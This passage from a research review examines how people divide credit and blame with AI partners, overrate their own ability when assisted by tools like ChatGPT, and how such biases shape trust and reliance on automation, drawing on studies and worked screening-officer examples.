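Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect is strong enough to counteract self-serving bias, but their fourth experiment suggests that the two exist side by side. Participants who imagined working with an AI assigned themselves 55.6 points of responsibility, while those who read about an employee called Jo in the same position assigned Jo 64.1, a gap of 8.5 points in participants' own favour. With a human colleague, the gap was 9.8. The difference between the two gaps was well within chance, so replacing the colleague with an AI raised participants'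 and Jo's shares by about the same amount and left people's leniency towards themselves almost unchanged.

This leniency may reflect the actor-observer asymmetry rather than self-serving bias in the strict sense. Distinguishing the two would require a story about a success, and all four experiments dealt with failure.

People also disagreed more than the averages show. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points for people who imagined working with an AI and 24 for those who imagined working with a colleague. The AI group's average was 48, but with that much spread, most of them can't have chosen a number close to the middle. Some put nearly all the responsibility on themselves and others put hardly any. A fair number may well have blamed the machine, while others blamed themselves enough to pull the average up.

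### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in what people did, what the machine was, and which answers the researchers compared.

| Study | What people did | Machine's role | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Copied a movement | Trainer and judge | Good and bad ratings | Self-serving |
| Brown and colleagues (own journeys) | Recalled a journey | Navigation aid | Good and bad journeys | Self-serving |
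| Serenko and Cocosila | Imagined office work | Assistant | Good and bad outcomes | No general bias |
| Jia and colleagues | Hunted for treasure | Teammate | Winning and losing | No significant effect |
| Coutts and colleagues | Took a quiz | Random quantity | Good and bad feedback | No bias with the robot |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined a lending error | Teammate | AI and human partners | More responsibility beside the AI |

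Part of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose an officer takes 60 per cent of the credit when she and a colleague succeed, and 45 per cent of the blame when they fail. With a program as her partner, she takes 75 per cent of the credit and 55 per cent of the blame. She accepts more blame with the program than with her colleague, as Nyilasy's participants did. But she is also more self-serving with the program, because the gap between credit and blame is 20 points instead of 15. These numbers are invented, but no result in the lending experiments rules them out.

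Whether people do a task or only imagine it probably matters too. In both studies that found a self-serving bias, people explained something they had done, and the treasure hunt showed a tendency in the same direction. People who only imagine a failure have little pride to protect, and they may answer as they think a decent employee would. The quiz is an exception, since students took it themselves and showed no bias with the robot, but that robot had no ability they could fault. The six studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but they give a reason to prefer experiments with real tasks.

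*Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (Li, Cui and Hsieh, 2024) proposes an experiment using a simulated self-driving car, which the researchers built so that participants could explain results they had helped to produce. The paper sets out hypotheses and a method but reports no results, so it adds no evidence for the bias, although it opens by stating that users of automation are prone to it. It also defines the bias unusually, as overestimating one's own contribution to the team and underestimating the automation's. By that definition, a driver who blames herself entirely for a crash would be self-serving. To test the bias in the usual sense, the researchers would have to compare how drivers divide credit for safe trips with how they divide blame for crashes.

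In the lending stories, people held the human more responsible than the machine, even though the causes were as unclear as possible and nobody could have disproved an excuse that blamed the machine. When causes are unclear, people seem to rely on assumptions about who was in charge. The situations with the Office assistant left less room for assumptions and excuses because they described what the assistant had done and the result.

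The lending errors were also moral failures, while the other studies dealt with performance. The severity of the harm seems to matter little, since observers divided responsibility similarly whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers. The wording of the question may matter more. "Who is responsible?" can mean "who caused this?" or "who should answer for it?", and a bank can discipline an employee but not a piece of software. The officer could sincerely say both that she is responsible for every bag that leaves her checkpoint and that the knife got through because the program can't recognise ceramic. The first statement would count as evidence against the bias in Nyilasy's experiments, but only the second is an attribution in Weiner's sense and affects what she expects the program to do next.

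Finally, people may treat a machine as a tool or as a teammate. Johnson, Veltri and Hornik (2008) found that people gave a computer more responsibility when its interface had more social cues. The lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared an AI with a person, and people put most of the responsibility on the human even when the AI was called a teammate. The two results are compatible if people give the least responsibility to a plain tool, more to a machine that seems like a partner, and the most to another person.

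Ranking the machines by autonomy gives a similar order, from the paper map to the assistant that interrupts. If autonomy is the main influence, the lending results may not last as organisations give AI systems more authority to act alone. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if people believed that an AI had broad powers or that its human partner had to follow a fixed procedure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a related study of outside observers, found that changing an AI's agency changed how far people saw it as the cause of harm, although they still tended to blame the human more. An officer whose program can send bags to the aircraft without asking her might therefore blame it more for knives that get through. The evidence from Office users suggests that she would also give it more credit when no knives get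 through.

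## Counting AI's contribution as one's own ability

When a screening program outlines a knife, the officer may remember the knife as one she found herself. Treating a success that depended on a machine as evidence of one's own skill is an error we can call *absorbed credit*. It differs from calling the program lucky, which underrates the program, because the officer overrates herself and may have no opinion of the program at all.

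Suppose the program outlines 80 of every 100 knives, and the officer would find 60 of every 100 by herself. If the knives the program misses are no harder for her than the others, she will find 12 of those 20, and together they will find 92. That figure accurately describes the checkpoint's performance, but if she concludes from it that she would find nearly as many alone, she is counting the program's contribution as her own ability.

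Students in the Dutch number task could avoid this mistake because they answered before they saw the program's answer. People who work with a chatbot seldom record their own answer first. A lawyer may describe a case to the chatbot, reject its first draft of a letter, ask for a firmer tone, rewrite two paragraphs and approve the result. The letter naturally feels like hers because she made real decisions and good requests help produce good answers. The saved chat shows who typed each sentence, but she can't judge her own ability from it because it doesn't show what she would have written without help.

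### Internet search and other outside help

The idea predates chatbots. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues found that searching online led people to count information from the internet as their own knowledge. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Both groups had the same text, so what it taught them can't account for the searchers' extra confidence.

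People may count outside knowledge as their own even without looking anything up. *Too humble for words*, a paper on intellectual humility, cites evidence that people think they could answer more factual questions on their own when the internet is available than when it isn't. They also rate their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher when told that experts understand it.

Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer studied when people notice their reliance on help. In the eight experiments of *Harder Than You Think* (2021), with 2,440 participants, people judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. A delay presumably gives people time to discover that they are stuck. If so, showing an outline at the same time as the X-ray image makes it harder for the officer to judge her own ability, because she never finds out whether she would have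 seen the knife without it.

In the experiment reported in *Conveniently dependent or naively overconfident?*, men who had received help tended to overestimate their own capability, while women were more inclined to keep using the help and to pick an easier task. The men and women performed equally well.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The best-known study with a language model is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), which a journal later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of its two experiments, 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the entrance test for US law schools. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved "using the AI".

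Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems, so ChatGPT seems to have added about three and a half correct answers. Participants overestimated their total by about the same number.

The second experiment added a group without AI and promised participants a bonus for an accurate estimate.

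| | First experiment, ChatGPT | Second experiment, ChatGPT | Second experiment, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Problems solved | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Participants' estimate | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much as ChatGPT users did. With ChatGPT, people solved 3.60 more problems on average, and their estimates rose by almost the same amount, 3.51. The first experiment had suggested that AI makes the overestimate larger, but its comparison group came from another study. The second experiment is a better guide because it had its own control group.

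To tell whether people count AI's contribution as their own ability, we need to know what they think they could do alone. An inflated estimate of a joint score doesn't show this, but the first experiment measured it. Participants estimated before the session that they would solve 11.64 of the problems without AI, and afterward they estimated 11.61. Both estimates are about two problems above the earlier sample's 9.45, so participants probably did overrate themselves, but they did so before they started, and working with ChatGPT made no difference.

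Participants' average estimate of how many problems ChatGPT would solve on its own rose from 16.54 before the session to 17.74 after it, though the true figure was 13.65. Some participants must have typed numbers above 20, because the answers vary more than a 20-point scale allows. But in the two performance groups where the spread looks normal, the average estimates after the session were 17.7 and 18.0, so the overestimate is real.

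This is fairly strong evidence against absorbed credit, at least within one session of about 42 minutes. But participants had answered the same question earlier and may have repeated their answers. The question also told them to leave the AI out, an instruction a lawyer admiring her AI-assisted letter wouldn't get. About 59 per cent relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the problem and taking the answer, and people who work that way would find it hard to mistake the reasoning for their own.

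A smaller group of 31 people described the work as a joint effort, using phrases like "we did this". They solved no more problems than the people who relied heavily on the AI, but they estimated 18.2 correct answers, compared with the heavy users' 16.8. The researchers sorted people into these groups afterwards and drew no conclusion from the difference, but it would be worth testing whether people who see the work as joint later come to credit it to themselves alone.

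HIIT's news item about the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This claim is based on a correlation of 0.21 between people's technical understanding of AI and their overestimates, which means that technical understanding explains about 4 per cent of the variation in those overestimates.

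### Newer studies

Much of the same team studied the question again with newer models. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten similar problems and varied how much of the model's reasoning they saw. All three groups thought they had solved about 8 problems. They had actually solved 6.2 with only the model's answer, 6.1 with a summary of its reasoning and 5.5 with the full reasoning. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10.

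The overestimate replicated, although the choice of problems probably contributed to it. The researchers picked problems on which both of their models scored 5 out of 10. A participant who expected the AI to do well on a standard test would have been too optimistic even if she judged her own ability accurately. Since everybody had AI, the experiment can't show whether AI caused the overconfidence. In Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* (2025), 90.6 per cent of 128 people were overconfident at predicting strangers' incomes before they had any AI help.

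*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found the opposite error. Its 704 participants were in five groups, all of which underestimated their scores on a six-point final test, on average. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 points and the group with AI alone by 0.53. The gap was smaller with AI, as one would expect if people had counted some of the AI's contribution as their own ability, but differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves evidently depends a great deal on the task.

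### Theories of self-evaluation with AI

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain such findings. Maier (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, describes eight "axes" that run from the role AI plays in a task to the accuracy of the person's self-evaluation. The seventh deals with absorbed credit, which Maier calls the erroneous attribution of success. The risk is supposed to rise when

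- trust in the AI exceeds its verified reliability,
- the person hands over more control of the thinking,
- the AI's contribution is hard to see, and
- the person does little checking of her own.

The framework is theoretical. Maier says that nobody has validated its axes as variables and that the arrows linking them show only a direction. The empirical findings come from other people's studies, including findings that people overestimate their results with AI and that feedback from a language model does not, on average, make their self-evaluations more accurate. The framework defines one quantity that researchers can measure directly, the absolute difference between judged and actual performance. To detect whether people count AI's contribution as their own ability, however, researchers would have to measure that difference for performance without AI.

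The logic problems are a rough test of Maier's account. Participants trusted ChatGPT well beyond its reliability, and many let it do the thinking and checked little, so three of Maier's four conditions were present. Yet their opinion of their own unaided ability did not change. The third condition was missing, because the chat window showed exactly what ChatGPT had contributed. If Maier is right, visibility may matter more than the other conditions, and a tool that silently completes people's sentences or code should lead them to count more of its contribution as their own ability than a chatbot does.

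Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of people's output, their understanding, the accuracy of their confidence and their opinion of their own ability. On this view, people raise their opinion of their ability roughly in line with the output. Koch relies mainly on the ChatGPT experiments and says they show a widening gap between performance and self-assessment, but the control group in the second experiment had the same gap.

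### Pride or poor bookkeeping

When people count a good machine's work as their own ability, they come away with a higher opinion of themselves, so the mistake is self-serving in its effect. But it may have nothing to do with pride. Someone who doesn't keep track of where an answer came from will make the same mistake, much as people can repeat a friend's joke believing they made it up.

The search experiments support this second explanation. People who searched for an explanation claimed more ability than those who only read it, though both groups had equal reason to think well of themselves. Hearing that experts understand something also raises people's ratings of their own understanding, though it gives them no success to take credit for. Nor does a delay before help arrives make people less vain.

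The results with chatbots fit this explanation too, though less clearly. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who enjoyed using the system more also overestimated their scores more, while trust in it did not account for the overestimate. They think people mistake a smooth, pleasant experience for good performance. But people rated the system after the test, so they may instead have liked it because they thought it had helped them do well. In the earlier study, the promised bonus for accuracy did not shrink the overestimates, which suggests that participants believed their own estimates. But the bonus was only 50 pence, and people can sincerely believe something because it pleases them.

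*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measured self-serving explanations directly in an experiment. The bias index was 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who also answered a short reflection prompt before giving a final answer. The prompt also cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 62.4 to 39.7 per cent, so the students who reflected had fewer errors that were really ChatGPT's fault. The index could therefore have fallen without any change in how fairly they explained their results, which makes it hard to conclude from the drop that the bias was mostly inattention rather than pride.

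A bad program would help distinguish the two explanations better than a good one. Say the officer works for a month with a program much less accurate than she is, and they give one joint answer for each bag. If she has lost track of who contributed what, she will count some of the program's failures as her own and think less of her ability. If pride is the cause, she will remember the successes as hers and the failures as the program's, which would match the self-serving results in some of the joint-outcome experiments.

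### Developers who gave AI too much credit

People can also make the reverse mistake and credit a machine with work they did themselves. The clearest test of this is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24 per cent. After the study they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but AI had increased it by 19 per cent.

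A task that would take 60 minutes without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A developer who knew it had taken 71 minutes, and believed AI had saved a fifth of the time, must have thought she would have needed 89 minutes alone. She would be overestimating her unaided time by almost half an hour, and so underrating her own ability rather than taking credit for AI's contribution. Alternatively, she may have judged her unaided speed correctly and not noticed how long the task took with AI. The reported averages are consistent with both explanations.

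A common belief that AI saves time would explain the error better than pride does, since it would account for both the developers' forecasts and the experts'. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no stake in these developers' reputations, predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent and were further off than the developers.

The 19 per cent slowdown is a poor guide to how fast people work with AI today, because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and coding tools have improved enormously since then. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of evidence on AI-assisted programming, discusses the trial alongside later data from the software itself. By May 2026, records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams showed that individual developers were still getting more done. But the time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code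 change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer who feels faster today may therefore be right about her own work and wrong about the team's, because colleagues do some of the extra work when they check her code. These records come from ordinary work, not a randomised trial, so other changes in the teams may have contributed.

### Errors the supervisor could not catch alone

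When a supervisor counts the machine's contribution as her own ability, the error matters most when the machine fails. If the program can't recognise a new kind of blade, an officer who thinks the joint detection rate of 92 per cent is her own will expect to miss 8 of every 100 such blades, but working alone she misses 40. Her managers may make the same mistake if they take the checkpoint's record as proof that a capable human is backing up the program.

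She may also feel little doubt when she is wrong. In the second ChatGPT experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Confidence in wrong answers averaged 83 among people using ChatGPT and 73 among people working without it. Some increase was reasonable, since ChatGPT users were right on 67 per cent of the problems and the others on 49. But a person who is 83 per cent sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it. Koch cites another experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI system displayed, and stayed there after the AI was removed.

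Supervisors who mostly watch may face a similar problem. Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done* found that people who repeatedly watched others perform a skill became more confident that they could do it themselves, but didn't get better at it. They were watching people, not software, but an officer who sees a program outline thousands of knives could also come to feel that she knows how to spot them.

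Meanwhile, her real ability may decline. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students in which those who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better than a control group during practice, but 17 per cent worse once they had to work without it. If the same happened to the officer, her results with the program would improve while her unaided performance got worse, and only the improvement would appear in her statistics. She might even start to overrule the program that improved her results, since *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimate their own competence tend to rely too little on AI.

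## From explanations to trust and reliance

An officer's self-serving explanation of a result affects safety only if it changes what she does with the next bag. For that to happen, the explanation has to change how reliable she thinks she or the program is. That judgment has to change how much she trusts the program relative to herself, and that trust has to change whose answer she follows when they disagree.

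Suppose the screener and the program have equal records and each misses a knife. She blames the program's miss on a lasting defect, so she lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 70 bags in 100 to 68. She blames her own miss on a bad night's sleep and leaves her estimate of herself at 70. She now trusts herself slightly more than the program, so she keeps her own answer the next time they disagree about a bag. Weiner's expectancy principle covers the step from explanation to expectation. The evidence for the later steps, to trust and reliance, comes mostly from research on automation.

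### Trust and self-confidence in a juice plant

In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by the psychologist Neville Moray, Lee (1992) studied the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In the experiments that Lee and Moray published, people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time, whichever way they ran it. After each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

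Dzindolet and colleagues report that people's use of the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. Trust in the automation is therefore not enough to predict whether someone will use it. An operator who thinks an automatic pump works 80 per cent of the time may well use it if she thinks she would get it right 60 per cent of the time, and run the pump by hand if she thinks she would get it right 90 per cent of the time.

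Once the operators had chosen manual or automatic control for a subsystem, they also seldom switched during that session, even after a failure. If a failure does not change what operators do, their explanation of it can hardly have much immediate effect on their behavior either. In Lee and See's framework, people switch only when the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. A small bias would then usually make no difference, but it could determine whether they switch when the gap is close to the threshold.

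People can also rely on a machine they have a low opinion of when they need its help. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, point out that people in the plant simulation used even unreliable automation when faults made the work too hard to manage by hand. Similarly, an officer with twenty bags waiting may accept a program's answers even if she thinks poorly of it.

### Where the bias enters the framework

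In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues wrote a framework for the US Army Research Laboratory that specifies where self-serving bias enters this process. In their account, a person's estimate of an aid depends on its actual reliability and on the bias toward automation, the common expectation that machines will be nearly perfect, while her estimate of herself depends on her actual reliability and on self-serving biases. She compares the two estimates to arrive at what they call the aid's *perceived utility*.

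The two biases can cancel out. If an officer overrates both herself and the program by ten points, her relative trust is right even though both estimates are wrong. Correcting only one would make her decisions worse.

Perceived utility affects reliance by changing both relative trust and effort. People who think the aid is better than they are may feel dispensable and stop trying. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks also increase reliance, because they make it harder to put in effort. In one set of experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues review, people relied too much on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do by hand.

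In the framework, "self-serving bias" has a broader meaning than in attribution theory. Some of the framework's examples concern explanations, such as exaggerating one's part in a group's work and in good outcomes. Others, such as underestimating how long tasks will take and being overconfident in negotiations, are mistakes a person can make without explaining any past result. Evidence that people overrate themselves therefore supports the framework without showing that biased explanations are the cause.

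### What a small bias does to two equal records

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much biased explanations could matter. The officer and the program each judged 100 bags and got 70 right. She dismisses a fifth of the program's successes as luck and a fifth of her own errors as accidents, and counts only the rest. She would then put her own accuracy at about 74% and the program's at about 65%.

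| | Successes counted | Errors counted | Perceived reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 56 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 56 ÷ 86 = 65% |
| Officer | 70 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 70 ÷ 94 = 74% |

She sees a nine-point gap between two equal records. If *r* is the program's actual reliability, it will seem equal to her when

0.8*r* ÷ [0.8*r* + (1 − *r*)] = 0.745

which gives an *r* of about 0.78. The program has to get roughly 78 bags right to look as good as an officer who gets 70.

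The two halves of the bias contribute about equally. If she only excuses her own errors, or only dismisses a fifth of the program's successes, the program needs to get about 74 bags right to seem her equal. The evidence that people call a machine's successes lucky is weak, and without that half of the bias the handicap is only about four points.

The bias does not always reduce accuracy. When both agents are right on 70 bags and the officer has no other information, she does equally well whichever she follows. If the program gets 90 right, she will think it gets 88 and correctly defer to it. An officer who always follows whichever agent seems more reliable loses accuracy only when the program's true score is between 70 and 78. Just below 78, she gets about eight more bags wrong in every 100.

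The result depends heavily on what she does with a dismissed outcome. She might reverse it instead of leaving it out, reasoning that she would normally have got her six excused errors right and the program would normally have got its 14 lucky successes wrong. She would then put herself at 76 per cent and the program at 56, and the program would need to get 95 bags right to seem equal to her. The handicap would be much larger, even though her explanations were no more biased than before.

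Students in Mayer's study gave half weight to scores they blamed on the computer, which is some reason to prefer the milder version. An officer who excused 40 per cent of her errors and gave those half weight would count her errors at 80 per cent of their full weight, as in the table. But the students were learning about their own abilities, and we don't know whether people discount a machine's results in the same way.

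### How a biased estimate can last

Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, modelled how this kind of bias develops over a career. The traders in their model infer their own ability from their successes and failures, but take too much credit for the successes. On average, they become more overconfident early in their careers, then judge their ability more accurately as they gain experience.

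A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the officer thinks she is equally likely to be skilled (right on 80 per cent of bags) or ordinary (right on 60 per cent). She is actually ordinary. By Bayes' rule, each success should multiply her odds of being skilled by 4/3, and each failure should halve them. After ten typical bags, with six right and four wrong, she should put the chance that she is skilled at 26 per cent. If she takes too much credit and multiplies the odds by 1.5 after each success, she will put it at 42 per cent. After 100 typical bags she will put it at 3 per cent, so she still learns that she is ordinary, but later than she should. If she multiplies the odds by 1.6 after each success, she will grow more confident with experience and never learn that she is ordinary.

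Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, start from the other end. The person in their model has a fixed, inflated opinion of her own ability but reasons correctly about everything else. She sees how well the team does and uses this to judge her teammate. In one version of the model, the team's average output is

*a* + *φ* − *L*(*e* − *φ*)

where *a* is her ability, *φ* (phi) is the teammate's, and *e* is her choice of action, such as how much work to hand over. *L* is the loss from an action that doesn't suit the teammate's ability.

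Suppose the officer overrates herself by 10 points, and each point of mismatch between *e* and *φ* lowers the team's output by half a point. She starts with the right opinion of the program and gives it the right amount of work, but the team does 10 points worse than she expected. She concludes that the program is 6.7 points worse than she thought, since that would explain 6.7 points of the shortfall directly and the other 3.3 as the result of giving it too much work. She then gives it too little work, the team's output falls by 3.3 points, and she takes this as further evidence against the program. If she waits each time until the average is clear, her estimate of the program will be 11.1 points too low after the second round and 14.1 after the third. It will settle at 20 points too low, twice the size of her original error about herself.

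Heidhues and colleagues call this learning self-defeating. If regulations had stopped the officer from changing how she used the program, her estimate would have stayed only 6.7 points too low. They also show that she ends up further from the truth when mistakes cause larger losses. If she lost 0.8 points per point of mismatch, her estimate would end up 50 points too low. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test that supports the theory. Letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not help, and in some cases made their beliefs less accurate.

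In Gervais and Odean's model, biased explanations produce overconfidence, whereas in the model by Heidhues and colleagues, overconfidence produces biased explanations, because a person who is sure of her own ability has to blame something else when results disappoint. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq likewise find that overestimating their ability leads people to take too much credit for success and blame outside factors too much. If researchers find only that overconfident supervisors blame the machine more, either account could be right.

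Hestermann and Le Yaouanq are more hopeful about the long run. In their model, overconfident people are too easily dissatisfied with their surroundings, but trying new surroundings leads them to revise their opinion of themselves. An officer who is disappointed by three programs in a row may begin to doubt their own ability.

The spiral also depends on the officer seeing only the joint result. In van Maanen's number task, students could see after every trial whether they and the program had each been right, and no spiral appeared. They underestimated the program by 7 per cent in the first block of 100 trials and 8 per cent in the second. They underestimated themselves by 5 per cent in the first block, but this error shrank in the second and was no longer statistically significant. The error about the program lasted, as one would expect if students excused its mistakes less readily than their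 own, but it barely grew.

### Keeping one's own answer

The best-known evidence of disuse comes from the soldier experiment, in which 81 per cent of students chose to be paid for their own answers, although they knew the program was far more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a related experiment in which 67 per cent ignored the program's answers after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

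A mild bias in explaining results can't account for choices like these. If a student was right on 80 per cent of the photographs and a program was right on 90, then with the weights used for the officer she would still rate the program higher, at 88 per cent against 83 for herself. To rate herself higher, she would have to dismiss more than a third of the program's successes and more than a third of her own errors, although the researchers had just told her both totals.

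Choosing her own answers also cost this student little. Students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, so she could expect $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the program's. Many people would give up 50 cents for the satisfaction of being paid for their own work.

Dzindolet and colleagues found more misuse than disuse when students saw the program's answer first, and concluded that the order of advice affects which mistake people make. But the experiments with the two orders also differed in what they measured, as one counted errors photograph by photograph and the other recorded a single choice about payment.

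Van Maanen made a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning students to see the program's advice before or after giving their own answer. The order made no difference to how often their final answers matched the program's (72.2 per cent when the advice came first, 72.5 per cent when it came second). Among students who trusted themselves more than the program, those who answered first agreed with it less often (68 per cent, compared with 72), but this difference just missed statistical significance.

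The order had a larger effect on how students rated themselves. Those who saw the advice first rated their own reliability at 63 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who answered first. They may have been counting the program's help as their own ability. But they gave all their answers after seeing the advice, so the higher figure could also be a fair estimate of how reliable those answers were.

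People underuse advice from other people as well as from machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. The participants relied too little on both. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students and also found that people were biased towards relying on themselves. But these students underused automated aids more than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

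Dzindolet and colleagues explain this with a "perfect automation" schema: people expect a machine to make no mistakes, so they notice every one. This explanation doesn't involve the student's pride, so she would lose faith in the machine just as quickly if she had no results of her own to defend.

### People who overrate themselves

If overrating oneself leads to disuse, people who overrate themselves should accept less advice. Gaole He and two colleagues tested this in *Knowing About Knowing* with 249 online participants. For each multiple-choice logic question, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers compared the estimate with the actual number.

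| Participants who | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 50% | 72% |
| Estimated it correctly | 53% | 61% |
| Overestimated it | 32% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores were much less willing to switch, as expected. But the researchers defined overestimation partly by the final score, which depended on whether people switched. For example, two participants might each think they got four questions right. One accepts a good correction from the AI and does get four. The other rejects it and gets three, so she counts as overconfident because she refused to switch, even though she rated herself no higher than the first participant did.

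A later stage of the experiment helps separate habit from luck. After a short tutorial, 87 participants who had misjudged their first score answered another six questions. The gap in accuracy between those who had underestimated themselves and those who had overestimated themselves shrank from 27 points to 4. Much of the original gap may therefore have been luck, although the tutorial could also have narrowed it. The gap in switching shrank much less, from 16 points to 12. Some people do seem persistently reluctant to take the AI's advice, but the experiment can't show whether this is because they overrate themselves. It would help to ask people, before they see any advice, how many questions they expect to get right alone, and compare that with how many they do.

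*Leaving money on the table* (2025) looked at how well people use diagnostic aids of different quality. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and the researchers compared their results with the best possible strategy. Participants always fell short of it, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had the most to gain from help.

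The bias in the officer's calculation predicts a different pattern. With her weights, a 70 per cent program looks five points worse than it is, a 90 per cent program two points worse, and a 95 per cent program only one. She should therefore make her best decisions with the best programs. The finding fits better if people hardly adjust to an aid's quality. An officer who is right on 70 of 100 bags and follows the program on half of their disagreements will score halfway between the two. With an 80 per cent program she gets 75, five fewer than if she had always followed it, and with a 90 per cent program she gets 80, ten fewer. Her loss doubles even though her habits and opinions haven't changed. The researchers also conclude that people fail to rely more on better aids.

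### What predicted reliance in the number task

Van Maanen's experiment is the most useful for testing the whole chain from explanations to reliance because it measured explanations, perceived reliability and reliance in the same people. When students who answered first disagreed with the program, they followed it only 52 per cent of the time.

Following the better agent only half the time could be sensible if students knew when they were right. If a typical student knew about 29 answers in 100, as assumed before, guessed the rest, and could tell which were guesses, she should have kept the answers she knew and accepted the program's answers to the rest. She would then have followed the program in about 85 per cent of their disagreements, far more often than the students did. A low opinion of the program can't be the main reason they followed it so little, because on average they thought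 it was better than they were.

Van Maanen used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result, to find what predicted students' tendency to keep their own answers. Relative trust here means trust in oneself minus trust in the aid, the reverse of the usual order. A coefficient of 0.32 means that students one standard deviation higher on that factor were 0.32 standard deviations higher in their tendency to keep their own answers, if the other factors were equal.

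| Factor | Coefficient | Share of variance explained by this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in oneself relative to the aid | 0.32 | 9% |
| Understanding of one's own reasoning relative to the aid's | 0.28 | 7% |
| Feeling responsible for the result | −0.29 | 8% |

Together the three factors explained 38 per cent of the variance in reliance. The table omits the 14 percentage points that the factors explained jointly.

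The regression did not include the students' explanations of errors. Van Maanen suggests that students were less optimistic about the program "probably" because they blamed its errors less on temporary and uncontrollable causes, but did not test this. Explanations could still have an effect through relative trust, though it is likely to be modest. Even if biased explanations had a correlation of 0.5 with relative trust, which would be high, a student one standard deviation more biased would be only about 0.16 standard deviations more inclined to keep her own answer.

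Another result counts against the idea that people make themselves look better by disparaging the machine. Students who rated their own reliability highly also tended to rate the program's highly, with a correlation of 0.45. Some may have given higher ratings in general, but if students who flattered themselves also disparaged the machine, we would expect the correlation to be negative or at least close to zero.

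The regression has limits too. Students filled in the questionnaire after each block, so they may have judged their trust from memory of how often they had followed the program. The researchers seem to have counted each student twice, as they did with the error ratings, which would make the coefficients look more certain than they are.

### Other reasons for keeping one's own answer

Several other explanations of disuse don't require any bias in how people explain results.

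People may choose their own answers over an aid's because they want to feel in control. Dzindolet and colleagues draw this idea from research on the *illusion of control*, in which people act illogically to feel that they are influencing events. Their own evidence for it is thin. Among students who learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent justified choosing their own answers by saying that they wouldn't earn more with the aid. They were right, so an illusion of control isn't needed to explain their choice.

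Other students felt they ought to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Students mentioned this duty more often when the aid was human, perhaps because being paid for another person's work feels worse than being paid for a program's. A sense of duty can therefore explain some disuse, but not why students disused automated aids more than human ones.

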